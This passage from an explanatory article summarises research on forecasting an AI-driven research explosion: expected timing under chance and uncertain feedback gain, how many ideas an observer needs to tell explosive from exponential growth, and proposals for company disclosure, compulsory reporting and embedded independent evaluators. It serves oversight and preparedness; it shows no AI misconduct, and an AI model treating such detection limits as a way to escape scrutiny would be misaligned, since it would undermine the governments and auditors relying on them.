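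In this model, the threshold stays at r = 1 regardless of chance, but chance widens the range of possible dates for the explosion. The total time to the explosion is the sum of all the waits, and each wait is on average shorter than the one before it by the same proportion.

If each idea doubles A, the expected waits add up to 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months, using the values from Chan and colleagues' 17-month estimate. There is a 90 per cent chance that the actual time falls between 10 and 32 months. If each idea improves A by only 1 per cent, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the 90 per cent range narrows to 15.5 to 17.9 months.

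As the explosion got closer, an observer's uncertainty about its date would shrink only in proportion to the time remaining, because after any number of ideas the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole. For ideas that double A, the expected time remaining is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. If a government needs a year to prepare and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time, it must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues start their scenario at 4.5 months, when it would already be too late to start preparing and have that chance.

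All this assumes that r is known. Li and colleagues also tried a hypothetical distribution for r, chosen to match the range of 0.73 to 2.09 that Chan and colleagues give for one field. Under this distribution, there is a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for the explosion is 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years. The average wait is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 lead to extremely long waits. Uncertainty about r matters more for long-range forecasts than the randomness of individual ideas.

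### How many ideas an observer must see

Li and colleagues then ask how soon an observer could tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. Their observer records how long each of the first n ideas takes to arrive, then decides once between the two, with at most a 5 per cent chance of mistaking either for the other. The number of ideas needed depends on ℓ, which is how much each idea raises the logarithm of the arrival rate.

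A single wait reveals little, because waits vary so much. By the kth idea, the logarithm of the rate has risen by kℓ, and the evidence from that wait is roughly proportional to (kℓ)². Adding up n waits gives evidence proportional to ℓ²n³. For small ℓ, the observer therefore needs

n ≈ 3.19 ℓ^(−2/3)

If each idea has one-eighth as much effect, the observer needs four times as many ideas, but the logarithm of the pace rises only half as much before detection, so smaller ideas give earlier warning.

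| Effect of each idea on A | Ideas needed | Expected time until detection | Expected time left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 per cent better | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubled | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

When the observer detects the acceleration, progress is only about 1.7 times as fast as at the start if each idea raises A by 1 per cent, but already more than ten times as fast if each idea doubles A.

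Li and colleagues deliberately made this test easy. The observer knows the original pace and exactly how much each idea speeds up the next, sees every idea arrive, and knows that any acceleration began with the first idea. If the original pace were unknown, the observer would probably need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If the effect of each idea could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of ideas would be enough.

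Observers don't agree on what counts as an idea. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. A day later someone found a sign error, and three of the manuscripts had to be withdrawn. A count of new results can therefore change after publication, and the number of manuscripts is a poor guide to how much each one matters.

People inside an AI company can see many small improvements as they happen, while the public sees a new model every few months. In this test, a coarser record can never give an earlier warning than the full record, and it may give a much later one.

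Progress can also accelerate without crossing a threshold. The test compares an explosion with steady growth once research is fully automated. Before then, growth speeds up whenever automation raises k, even if k never reaches 1. An observer who detects an acceleration would therefore still have to measure the loop gain separately to know whether the loop could sustain itself.

### Data that companies could publish

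Much of the missing information already exists inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know what share of its research spending each company puts into staff, experiments and running AI systems for research, and how fast each part is growing. They also ask for total research spending and a price index built by the companies, because the price of computing power falls quickly while wages do not.

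To measure how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, researchers need to know how much computing power was used to train models released since 2024. With results from several scales of training, they could test the calibration's assumption that better algorithms and more computing power affect capability equally.

Measuring how research effort responds to capability requires more than accounts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized trial to measure how much extra research a more capable model brings, as well as tests of AI systems on real problems in training language models. If the new model were one point better on the index, the trial would have to distinguish a 9 per cent gain from a 15 per cent gain, which may take many teams. A bigger step between models would make the difference easier to measure.

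Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making some of this reporting compulsory, because companies use their newest systems internally first and current voluntary reports are incomplete. The reports would go to governments and outside auditors and cover the bottlenecks in research, the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of algorithmic progress. They also propose placing independent evaluators inside some AI companies. These evaluators could check figures like Anthropic's 26 per cent, which for now depends on the judgement of the company's own models.
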